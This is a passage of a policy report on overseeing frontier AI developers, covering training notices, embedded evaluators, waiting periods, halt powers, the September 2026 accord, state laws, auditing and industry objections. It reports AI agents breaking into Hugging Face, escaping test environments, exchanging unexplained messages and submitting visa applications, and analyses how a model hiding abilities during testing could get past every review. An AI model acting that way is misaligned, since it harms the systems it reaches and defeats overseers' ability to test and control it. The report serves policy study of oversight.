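From this, officials would learn when a run was starting, how large it was and what dangers the company expected. They could then arrange for testers, inspect the company's security or ask why it expected its safeguards to hold. They would learn little about the model's abilities, because it would not exist yet.

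Companies could also avoid a threshold by splitting up the training. Suppose Heron's company trains a successor in three stages of 6 × 10²⁵ operations each. Each stage is below the 2023 threshold of 10²⁶, but the total is 1.8 × 10²⁶. A notice rule therefore has to count all the computing that goes into a model, including later rounds of reinforcement learning.

The main drawback is the risk of leaks. Rivals could use a government list of planned runs to learn how much each company was spending and when to expect its next model, and foreign spies would want the list too. Officials could limit the damage by recording only a rough size and start date for each run, and by reading the security plans at the company's offices without taking copies.

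### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei proposed that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. He pointed to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

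Anthropic committed on its own to working with embedded evaluators. In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this work had begun and that the September 2026 accord advocated similar steps across the industry. The accord is voluntary, and Amodei now wants a law requiring every frontier company to take part.

Unlike bank supervisors, who work for the state, the evaluators Amodei had in mind work for organisations such as METR, which a company invites in. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, comes closer to the banking model. Its independent examiners would work inside the companies and check them against a common hazard scale. Federal agencies would draw up that scale within six months, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. The proposal also cites the Pentagon, which stations staff in its contractors'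 factories to oversee weapons production.

Examiners who reported to the government would give it early warning of trouble. An examiner at OpenAI in May 2026, for example, could have told officials about the messages between agents that staff noticed two months before the Hugging Face break-in. However, OpenAI's own staff did not understand the messages, so access would have helped only if the examiner had the expertise and time to investigate them. Unless officials had other powers, they could respond to a warning only by asking the company to look into it.

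The main drawback is that companies could lose secrets, since evaluators see methods that rivals would want to copy. Anthropic's agreement with METR let the company redact any non-public information, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had redacted material. It could also question Anthropic's reporting, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early warning threshold.

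A government could learn more than the public did by having its officials read the full version on the company's premises. They could then check METR's reasoning, but a leak would do more damage. Evaluators who stay at one company for years may also come to see things as its staff do. Moving them between companies would help, but the same people would then know several competitors' secrets.

### Disclosure of internal deployments

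A company would have to tell the government when it starts using a powerful new model internally. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. Under Amodei's November plan, a company would have to complete a risk assessment when it deployed a new frontier model internally, and disclose serious incidents.

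California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act already requires a weaker form of disclosure. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developers write both the assessments and the summaries. Anthropic's staff had Mythos for about three months before the public got Fable 5, so a quarterly summary could reach officials after most of that period of internal use had passed.

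A more useful report would name the model and give its test results, the number of people and agents using it, and the systems it can reach. Officials could then ask to test the model before the company widened access. They could also see when a company's internal models were becoming much more capable than its public ones. Without METR's chart, nobody outside Anthropic could have seen this happening there.

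Frequent reporting would slow research, so the duty could have the same triggers as an internal board's review and leave out minor updates.

A harder problem is that if officials learn a company has an unreleased model with exceptional hacking abilities, some of them may want to use it. In the United States, the NSA, a spy agency, decides which models the June executive order covers. Amodei himself warned in June that AI could give governments enormous power and let them bypass democratic oversight. A disclosure law could forbid agencies from using safety reports for any other purpose, but it would be very hard for outsiders to check that an intelligence agency was obeying.

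### Disclosure of AI's part in building new models

In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026) writes in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that the plan would give Washington a closer look at this work as a federal task force shapes the government's relationship with developers.

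Companies could report the kinds of figures METR examined in its study of Anthropic: benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. A government could use them to estimate whether a company was speeding up and how much of the change came from AI.

The estimates are very uncertain, though. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and a version that included models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. A government could reasonably carry on as before if the true figure were 1.1, but would need to act urgently if it were 2.9.

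In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation from the study put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement, less than a year away. He also acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

Regular figures on the rate of AI progress at several companies, all calculated the same way, would be more useful than a one-off report, because officials could see a sudden change even if they did not trust the exact level. A law could then tie other measures to these figures. For example, a company whose rate of progress passed a set level for two quarters in a row might have to accept government examiners.

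This kind of disclosure puts a company's most valuable secrets at risk, because it concerns how the company does research faster than its rivals. Anthropic's redactions suggest that companies would resist publishing much of this information. Companies would more readily accept giving confidential reports to a small government team, but then independent researchers could not check the government's conclusions.

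### A waiting period before a model helps build the next

Amodei's November essay also called for "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. One option is a waiting period during which a company may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Patel put the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days at first and possibly much longer later. Stanton reported that Anthropic already waits 14 days after training each model before letting it do research to improve future models. No law requires this wait.

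Patel would also require a model to be publicly available for at least 90 days before the company could use it to build a successor. Brinton similarly proposed that companies use only publicly released models for their own AI research.

The versions differ a lot in practice. Suppose Heron's company finishes training a successor, Heron 2, on 1 March and releases it on 1 June. If the company waits 14 days, as Anthropic does, Heron 2 can start work on Heron 3 on 15 March. With a 90-day wait, it can start on 30 May, and under Patel's version, on 30 August.

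The government would learn when each model finished training and what the company had used it for since. Testers could examine the model during the wait, and evaluators could check access logs to confirm that the company had not used it to develop its successor. Under Patel's version, millions of users would also try the model and find faults that no testing team had thought of.

One objection to Patel's version is that some models are too dangerous to release. Patel replies that a company that cannot trust a model with the public should not trust it to build the next one either. This is convincing if the danger is misalignment or weak monitoring, because a model that hides its actions is at least as dangerous in a research cluster as in a customer's office. The reply is less convincing if the danger is misuse, because a well-behaved model that knows how to make a biological weapon could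 be reasonably safe with a few hundred vetted employees but unsafe with the public. Patel's rule would treat both models the same way, and might push a company to release the well-behaved one too early.

A waiting period would slow research, but less than it first appears, because the company could keep using its previous model and would lose only the new one's extra help. Enforcement would be a harder problem, because a company could train its models in small steps and argue that none was "significantly" more capable than the last. Comparing each new model with the last one to complete a full wait would prevent this, because the small steps would add up.

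### Limits on the pace of the whole industry

A waiting period slows each company separately, but some people in the industry have also proposed limits that companies would share. In a July 2026 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, as the fifth of his principles, Amodei proposed legislation to moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

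On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

Companies may need the government's help even to make such an agreement. Amodei said in September that some forms of coordination would be legally challenging without government support, and competition authorities tend to be suspicious when rivals agree to hold back a product. The government would need comparable measurements from every company and a way to check them, which again raises the problem of protecting secrets.

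The main drawback is delay, which holds back useful products and sets developers back against competitors who have not signed up. To address the worry about China, Amodei proposes combining limits at home with tighter export controls on chips and stronger protection of model weights.

### Power to halt training

In a June essay, Amodei proposed that governments have the power to block releases, but only for four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power* (2026) contrasted this with President Trump's voluntary scheme and quoted an analyst who suspected a market leader of trying to "freeze the market". By November, Amodei had proposed extending this power to training and internal deployment. The attack on Hugging Face happened between the two essays, and he has named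 it as one of two reasons for wanting to slow down.

Officials could use this power sensibly only if they had some of the information described above. A notice that training has begun gives them no grounds to stop it, but they might have grounds if an examiner reported that agents had escaped their test environment or that someone had switched off monitoring.

A halt need not ruin the work, because developers save copies of a model during training and can usually restart from the latest one. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days in September and then resumed. Anthropic postponed the training of its next model from November to January, Stanton reported, to give staff time to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. But both companies chose their own timing, and a government order could leave thousands of expensive chips idle just as a rival was catching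 up.

A more serious danger is that governments could misuse their power. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, customers and reporters noticed within hours. Few people would notice if officials stopped a model the public had never heard of, and a company in a political dispute might not dare to complain. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

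One workable design would let officials order an immediate halt, perhaps for two weeks, but require them to go to court to extend it. The order would have to name the risk and the evidence, and the government would have to publish a version of it within a few months. Officials would still have time to deal with an emergency, and they would know that a judge and eventually the public would see their reasons.

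### What Britain could do

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report on 18 November 2026, the same month as Amodei's essay, and reached many of the same conclusions. It found ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, including no legal right of access to models, insufficient controls on training and internal deployment, and no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The committee also wanted mandatory incident reporting and better protection for whistleblowers, both of which could help officials learn about problems inside a company that had no examiners.

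The committee praised the AI Security Institute but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will get access to new models before release, or that a company will act when the institute's assessment is less favourable than its own. The committee concluded that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks to accept.

Britain could not enforce all of this alone. As the committee acknowledged, firms in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. Britain could require evidence about training and internal use before a company sells a model there, but a company keeping its best model for its own research would have nothing to lose by refusing. For that reason, the committee's call for evidence on a global convention may matter more than its domestic proposals. Britain holds the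 G20 presidency in 2027 and could use it to seek such a convention.

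## How outsiders check a company's internal review

Customers, investors and most governments cannot attend a frontier company's internal review or read its records. To find out whether the review works, they need an external auditor to check whether the company's controls exist and work. No American law requires a frontier developer to have such an audit before 2028, but six companies promised at the White House in September 2026 to have one.

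### The accord of September 2026

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

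The signed document has the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives nearly all of its contents. Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of the company's models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
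2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams running the controls and from the internal and external auditors. It also makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

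The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the four steps into law over time.

Banks have long used a similar arrangement, in which one group runs a process, another checks it, and an outside auditor checks both. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) pointed out that some of the steps were not new to AI companies either. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, already does much of what the fourth step requires. Its Safety Advisory Group matches the second step less closely, because it judges whether a model is safe enough, while the accord calls for people who check whether the tests and monitors behind that judgement worked.

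The accord covers training as well as deployment, so it applies to incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which a check at release would miss. But none of the four steps requires a company to hold back a model. The accord sets no capability threshold and no deadline for fixing a problem. A company could carry out every step and still release a model its own reviewers considered too dangerous.

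The value of the fourth step depends on who controls the board. Zuckerberg said that the companies' boards would "independently review" the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*). But he controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta and can replace directors who object to a launch. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, whose directors also oversee a rocket business.

### What "morally binding" leaves unenforced

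Trump called the accord "morally binding", but companies face no legal penalty for breaking it. New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) found no stated way to hold a company liable. The French lawyer Eric Barbry asked who would punish companies that did not comply, and pointed out that an audit would not prevent incidents. But he also thought companies could not simply ignore such a code while calls for regulation were growing.

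The accord is less than 400 words long and leaves out most of what an audit contract would contain. It does not define "independent", set a date for the first audit, specify what the auditor may see, or require anyone to publish the result. If a company hired the firm that had built its monitoring software, showed it a selection of logs and kept the report private, critics could argue that this defeated the accord's purpose but would struggle to prove a breach.

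Under the accord, each company chooses its own auditor, but the companies will write the standards together. Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework", which describes the standards better than the audits.

Existing law may still apply to what companies say about the accord. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies that deceive consumers, and publicly traded companies must not mislead investors. A company that falsely announced that an auditor had approved its controls would therefore risk legal action. A company that announced nothing would be safer, which is a reason to require publication. Large customers could also write the four steps into their contracts and make access to the auditor's report a condition of buying.

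The accord does not apply to companies that did not sign it. Microsoft, which develops its own models and owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, did not sign. Neither did Amazon, although its founder, Jeff Bezos, was among the executives who met Trump that day.

Over 20 other countries, including Germany and Canada, went further on 21 September, saying that developers should have to submit their most advanced models to testing and independent review, according to New Vision. The United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, did not sign the declaration, nor did Britain, France or Russia.

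### The task force under Jay Clayton

At the signing, Trump suggested a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, the Pentagon's chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, as Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

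The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. It has 120 days from then, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the members decided to ask the president's science advisers for a report on the dangers of AI, with "model control and accountability" as one of its three subjects. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord.

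Michael will build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. That week, the task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

The meeting did not cover new laws or rules. Gold (2026) wrote in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the task force is concentrating on existing law to make companies behave responsibly. Existing law could still have force, since Ferguson's FTC polices deceptive claims and the Commerce Department showed in June what an export control order can do. But neither power was designed to enforce an audit. The FTC would need a misleading statement or unfair conduct to act, and an export order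 is a drastic response to a missing auditor's report.

The reporting system may be the most useful of these plans, because it would let officials compare audits with what companies report. If an auditor approved a company's controls in March and the company reported three escapes in April, officials would have a good reason to question the auditor. The working group could also define what counts as an independent auditor and set a date for the first reports.

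The task force's second job, according to Trump's announcement, is "to ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI. On the day of the signing, he also promised never to stifle the technology's growth. Officials with both jobs may hesitate to publicise an unfavourable audit of a leading American company.

### How the accord compares with existing law

Three US states have passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, unless the federal government overrides them. In Europe, companies can sign a Code of Practice to help show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

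| | Who is covered | What they must show | To whom | By when | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 accord | The six signatories | Internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside audit and board oversight | A committee of the company's own board | No date | None |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | A safety framework, a report on each new frontier model, and critical incidents | The public; incidents go to the Office of Emergency Services | Model report by release; incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
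| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | A safety framework and critical incidents | The public; incidents go to the state | From January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar disclosures, plus an annual independent audit | The public and the state | From January 2027; audits from 2028 | Civil penalties |
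| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with models that pose systemic risk, generally those above 10²⁵ operations | A safety framework, a risk report on each model, usually with outside evaluation, and serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | Model report by release; incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None under the Code; under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

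*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains the reasoning behind California's law. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management because they have much of the expertise, but it makes them disclose the evidence behind it so that public bodies can check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Checking is the less developed half of the approach, and the report urges California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

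California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework. This turns a company's promises about its internal review into legal duties, but the company still decides what to promise. It is much harder to show that a company broke a promise of "appropriate" testing than that it missed an exact pass mark. OpenAI's May framework omits the Safety Advisory Group's duty to judge thresholds and safeguards, which suggests how much a company's legal duties can depend on the drafting. A regulator could reduce this problem by listing the decisions that every framework must assign to a named person or group.

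Incident reporting also has gaps. Under SB 53, a company's loss of control over a model generally counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone might fit neither category. Ziosi and colleagues want California to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The federal reporting system would help if it covered hacks that injure nobody, as Michael's plan suggests.

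The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature originally passed it, would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul replaced much of the bill with wording close to California's, according to the newsletter post *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*. The final law requires companies to describe their safety practices and report incidents, with penalties of up to $3 million.

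Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A yearly audit cannot check every release before it happens. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so an annual auditor could find both already in use. The audit could show whether the company's reviews generally work, but someone else would have to examine each model before release.

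The EU Code generally requires signatories to use independent outside evaluators for their riskiest models. It makes exceptions if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could become important, because few people have the necessary skills.

The penalties also differ greatly in size. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in less than half an hour, so the fine would hardly affect a decision about a major launch. Under the AI Act, the same company could be fined up to $600 million. Bad publicity may deter companies more than the state fines do, but only if outsiders learn about the violation.

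### What an auditor can check

An auditor can usually establish whether a company followed its procedure. At the company behind Heron, the invented coding agent, dated files would show whether the board chose its 12-point margin before or after seeing the test results. A digital fingerprint of the weights would show whether the model on sale is the one the testers examined. The auditor could also see whether the managers responsible for each condition did their work, and whether anyone renewed the approval when it expired after 60 days.

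Auditors can do some of this work by checking only a sample. The company says it checked the identity and work of all 150 security firms that can use Heron. If it skipped the check for 15 of them, an auditor who opened 15 files at random would have about an 80% chance of finding at least one missing check. With 30 files, the chance would be above 95%. The auditor has to choose the files, because the company could leave out the incomplete ones.

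An auditor can also test the controls directly. In a drill, the auditor might give the monitoring system a record of an agent trying to reach the internet, then measure how long staff take to stop the job. A surprise drill might have shown OpenAI how slow its staff were to stop a job before the company learned this from the September 2026 escape.

The accord's wording limits how much a company has to learn from such checks. The outside auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), but the company decides what is intended. OpenAI had underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face, so it was not monitoring it. An auditor who checked only whether the existing monitors worked as planned could have approved them shortly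 before the attack.

A better brief would also ask the auditor which models and activities have no monitoring, and who decided they did not need it. An auditor can answer both questions from records and interviews. The board committee could then see what the company had assumed, although the answers would not prove that the company was wrong.

### Why the judgement is harder to check

An auditor can confirm that Heron's board applied its 60% threshold correctly, but has no document that shows whether 60% was the right threshold. A lower threshold might have been safer, or it might have kept a useful product from honest customers for no benefit.

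A record without disasters is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a board has approved 20 models and none has caused serious harm. If each approval had carried a 14% chance of serious harm, the board would still have a clean record about 5% of the time. So 20 good outcomes cannot rule out a level of risk that few people would accept.

Auditors can learn more by comparing what the reviewers predicted with what happened. Heron's board had allowed a margin of 12 points for six months of gains, but one customer's tools used up nine of them in six weeks. The company had followed its rule, so auditors would miss this if they looked only at compliance. To examine the board's judgement, they would ask whether 12 points was still enough.

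An auditor can also give the complete file to a second group of experts without telling them what the company decided. If they would have held back a model that the company released, the auditor can trace the disagreement to a particular assumption. The second group could be wrong, but if several groups are all more cautious than the company, its reviewers are probably too willing to approve releases.

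### METR's work at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is the best example so far of outsiders checking a frontier company's judgement. METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving. It also reviewed the part of the company's August risk report on AI doing research, and found that this part understated how much the company's progress was accelerating.

A check of procedure alone could easily have missed this problem, because Anthropic had written a risk report and had covered the subject. METR found it by making its own estimate and comparing that with the company's account.

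The finding does not establish that Anthropic deliberately misled anyone. METR's own estimates varied widely, and it had several more months of evidence when it published in November. California's law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Anthropic's statement could well fall within that exception, since the disagreement is over such an uncertain estimate.

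Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could use that evidence in forming its conclusions, but readers had to trust METR's interpretation of it. Readers at least knew that material was missing and could allow for that.

Future agreements could make redactions more acceptable in two ways. The auditor could confirm in the published report that the redacted evidence supports the conclusions, and state whether someone reading only the public part would reach different conclusions. A second auditor, bound by the same confidentiality rules, could read the full version and publish a short opinion on it. Neither measure would reveal Anthropic's research methods.

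METR also had access only because Anthropic invited it. No law required Anthropic to do so or to act on the findings. A company with more to hide would be less likely to invite outside reviewers, so a good result at a company that volunteered is little evidence about companies that have not.

### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose a company's internal review misses 20 of every 100 dangerous models. If an outside review also has a 20% miss rate and makes its mistakes independently, it catches 16 of those 20, and the two reviews together miss 4%.

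A second review helps much less if it relies on the same evidence as the first. For example, a model might hide an ability during testing, leaving nothing alarming in the company's report. An outside reviewer who reads only that report will be misled in the same way. If every mistake comes from the evidence, the second review misses the same 20 models as the first, and the combined miss rate stays at 20%.

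Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose that 10 of the 100 dangerous models look harmless in the company's tests, and that each reviewer independently misjudges 10 of the other 90. Each reviewer still misses 20 in total. If two reviewers read the same report, they both miss the 10 models that looked harmless. Each misjudges one in nine of the other 90, so they both misjudge only about one of those, and about 11 dangerous models get past both reviewers.

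Now suppose the outside reviewer runs separate tests that expose five of the 10 hidden cases. The two reviewers together then miss about seven. Adding a third reviewer who read only the company's report would instead have reduced the number missed from 11 to just over 10.

| Checks on 100 dangerous models | Models that get through |
|---|---|
| Internal review only | 20 |
| Two reviews that make the same mistakes | 20 |
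| Two reviewers reading the same report, half of whose mistakes come from the evidence | About 11 |
| The same two, plus a third reader of the report | About 10 |
| The same two, but the outside reviewer also runs tests that expose half the hidden cases | About 7 |
| Two fully independent reviews | 4 |

These figures assume that a warning from either review stops the release. If management ignored half of the outside reviewer's warnings, eight of the 16 models the outsider caught would still be released, even if the reviews were fully independent. With the four that both reviews missed, 12 would get through, so ignoring warnings could do as much damage as sharing evidence.

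Adding a second review can also delay more safe models. If each review wrongly objects to 10% of safe models and either can stop a release, two independent reviews will together delay 19% of safe models. When only one review objects, a company could limit the delay by setting a deadline for further tests before it decides whether to cancel the launch.

### What this means for access

The accord's four steps may provide fewer independent checks than they appear to. The internal team and the outside auditor both assess the company's controls, and the board committee receives reports from everyone else. If they all rely on the same test results, a model that behaves deceptively during testing could get past all of them. It could also get past government testers who accept the company's scores instead of running their own tests.

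An outside auditor needs to be able to produce new evidence, which requires access to the model itself, including a version that rarely refuses requests, and enough computing power to run long tests. The auditor should keep some of its questions secret from the company and, where it can, use methods that differ from the company's. For example, if the company relies on reading the model's chain of thought, the auditor might look only at what the model did.

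Raw records are better than summaries, because the person who writes a summary decides what to leave out. An auditor could choose a few days at random and read the complete logs of the company's agents from those days. The choice has to be random, since the company may not have recognised the most important events, as happened with the messages between OpenAI's agents in May 2026.

Outsiders can also learn from employees, who may know about doubts that never reached the written report. California's law requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, and it protects staff who assess and manage the gravest risks when they report certain dangers. That protection leaves out many engineers who might notice a problem by chance. An auditor can reach some of them by choosing whom to interview and meeting them without their managers.

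Wider access increases the risk of leaks, so the company will want to restrict it. The company can reasonably require auditors to work on its premises and leave their notes there. But if it shows them only documents its own reviewers have already seen, it loses most of the benefit of a second check.

### Who should pay the auditor

An auditor is also less independent when management hires and pays it, because it has a reason to avoid findings that would lead management not to renew its contract. Both the auditor and the internal reviewers face the most pressure when management most wants to launch a model. They may therefore err towards approval in the same cases, even if they use different evidence.

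*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed how pollution auditors were chosen, paid and checked. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment does not show how much payment alone mattered. AI companies also have no simple equivalent of a pollution reading that an inspector can repeat. Still, a regulator could copy the main features by charging developers a fee, assigning the auditors itself and having a second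 team repeat a few of their tests.

METR avoided depending directly on Anthropic by working there unpaid. An auditor that works this way needs donors, who have interests of their own and may stop giving. A public programme that covered every large developer each year would need steadier funding.

Outside review need not cost much. METR's work on one subject at one company took the equivalent of about two and a half people working for 11 weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's time. Covering four subjects at five companies on the same scale would take about 11 people working for a year. Tests that need a lot of computing power would add to the cost, but the total would still be tiny compared with what these companies spend on training.

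Finding qualified people without ties to the companies may be harder than finding the money. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report about California's law, one has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third now works for the state office that receives incident reports. These moves show how small the field is, though they don't make the report wrong. An auditor who hopes to work for a company next year may go easy on it today, so an audit contract could bar auditors from taking a job at the company for a year or two. Their employer would probably have to pay them more to accept that.

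Until a law sets up a common fund to pay auditors, the board committee, rather than management, can choose the auditor. It could hire the auditor for a fixed term of several years, agree on the fee in advance, and publicly announce any early dismissal. The company would still pay, but the executives who want the launch could no longer threaten to end the contract.

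## Industry objections to binding regulation, and the replies

On the day six companies signed the September 2026 accord, President Trump told reporters that AI developers "understand that they have to self-police", as Kinnard reported in *'We can't stifle it': Trump says AI leaders 'have to self-police'* (2026). Some of the executives who met him that day agree, but others want laws. OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for mandatory rules, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants governments to be able to block a release.

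Binding regulation can require a company to publish information, submit a model for testing, or get official permission before release. A good argument against requiring permission may not apply to the other two requirements. An objection may also support using a company's internal review as a substitute for a law, or only as a supplement to one. The table classifies the six main objections by which requirements they apply to and which role they support for internal review.

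| Objection | Who holds it | What it counts against | Internal review as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation slows the United States against China | David Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg | A government veto, if it brings long delays | Supplement |
| Outsiders lack the knowledge to judge models | Eric Schmidt, in 2023 | Badly designed rules | Supplement |
| Each company can pace itself | Jensen Huang, Zuckerberg, Sacks | All regulation, if correct | Substitute, if correct |
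| Rules entrench large firms | Sacks, Huang | Badly designed rules | Supplement |
| Control over releases concentrates power | Zuckerberg, Sacks | A government veto, and rules that ignore how open weights work | Supplement |
| State laws differ | OpenAI | Badly designed rules | Supplement |

### Regulation would slow the United States against China

Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, argued in August 2026 that a federal AI agency would create long queues of models waiting for approval. This would handicap the United States against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints". He called such an agency a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue American driving licences, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*

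Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set out the argument more fully that month in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*:

1. Rivals copy new ideas within months, so even a two-month lead is very valuable.
2. Policies that slow American releases let foreign developers catch up.
3. Falling behind in AI would almost certainly harm national security more than any specific problem the technology causes.
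4. The United States should therefore avoid delaying releases, even by a month.

Some evidence suggested that American models had only a short lead over Chinese ones. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported in June that two security evaluations had found Chinese systems level with the best American models on cybersecurity. Holding back an American model achieves less if attackers can use an equally good Chinese one.

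But a delay before release shortens the American lead less than it first appears to. Suppose Chinese developers are two months behind, and the government holds every American model for 30 days while its developer trains the next one. Every American release then comes a month late, so the lead falls to one month and stays there for later models. It would shrink further only if the rule also slowed research, as a halt to training would, or if lost sales left companies with less to spend on research.

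Chinese developers may also learn from the American models they are trying to overtake. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026), the Trump administration has accused some of them of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer that relies on distillation has to wait for the American release too.

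Internal reviews also take time. The one for GPT-6 Astra took nearly four weeks. A month's delay helps China equally whether it comes from a company's own review or a government test. Anyone who accepts a delay for internal review already thinks that safety can be worth a month, and disagrees with regulators only about who should decide.

Kahn replied to Sacks that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. This reply is weak because a labelling rule need not delay a release. Kahn makes a better comparison with the Cold War, which the United States won while strictly regulating how companies made and transported nuclear material.

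Zuckerberg's own proposal removes much of the conflict. Developers would give the government technical staff and unfinished versions of a model during training, so that officials could find and fix weaknesses in critical systems before release. He also accepts that a company with a longer lead might do better to spend more time on new risks. A law could require this early access, which would leave government testers with less to do just before launch.

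The objection is therefore strongest against giving officials a veto with no time limit. Companies can publish frameworks, report incidents and undergo annual audits without delaying a release.

### Outsiders lack the knowledge to judge a model

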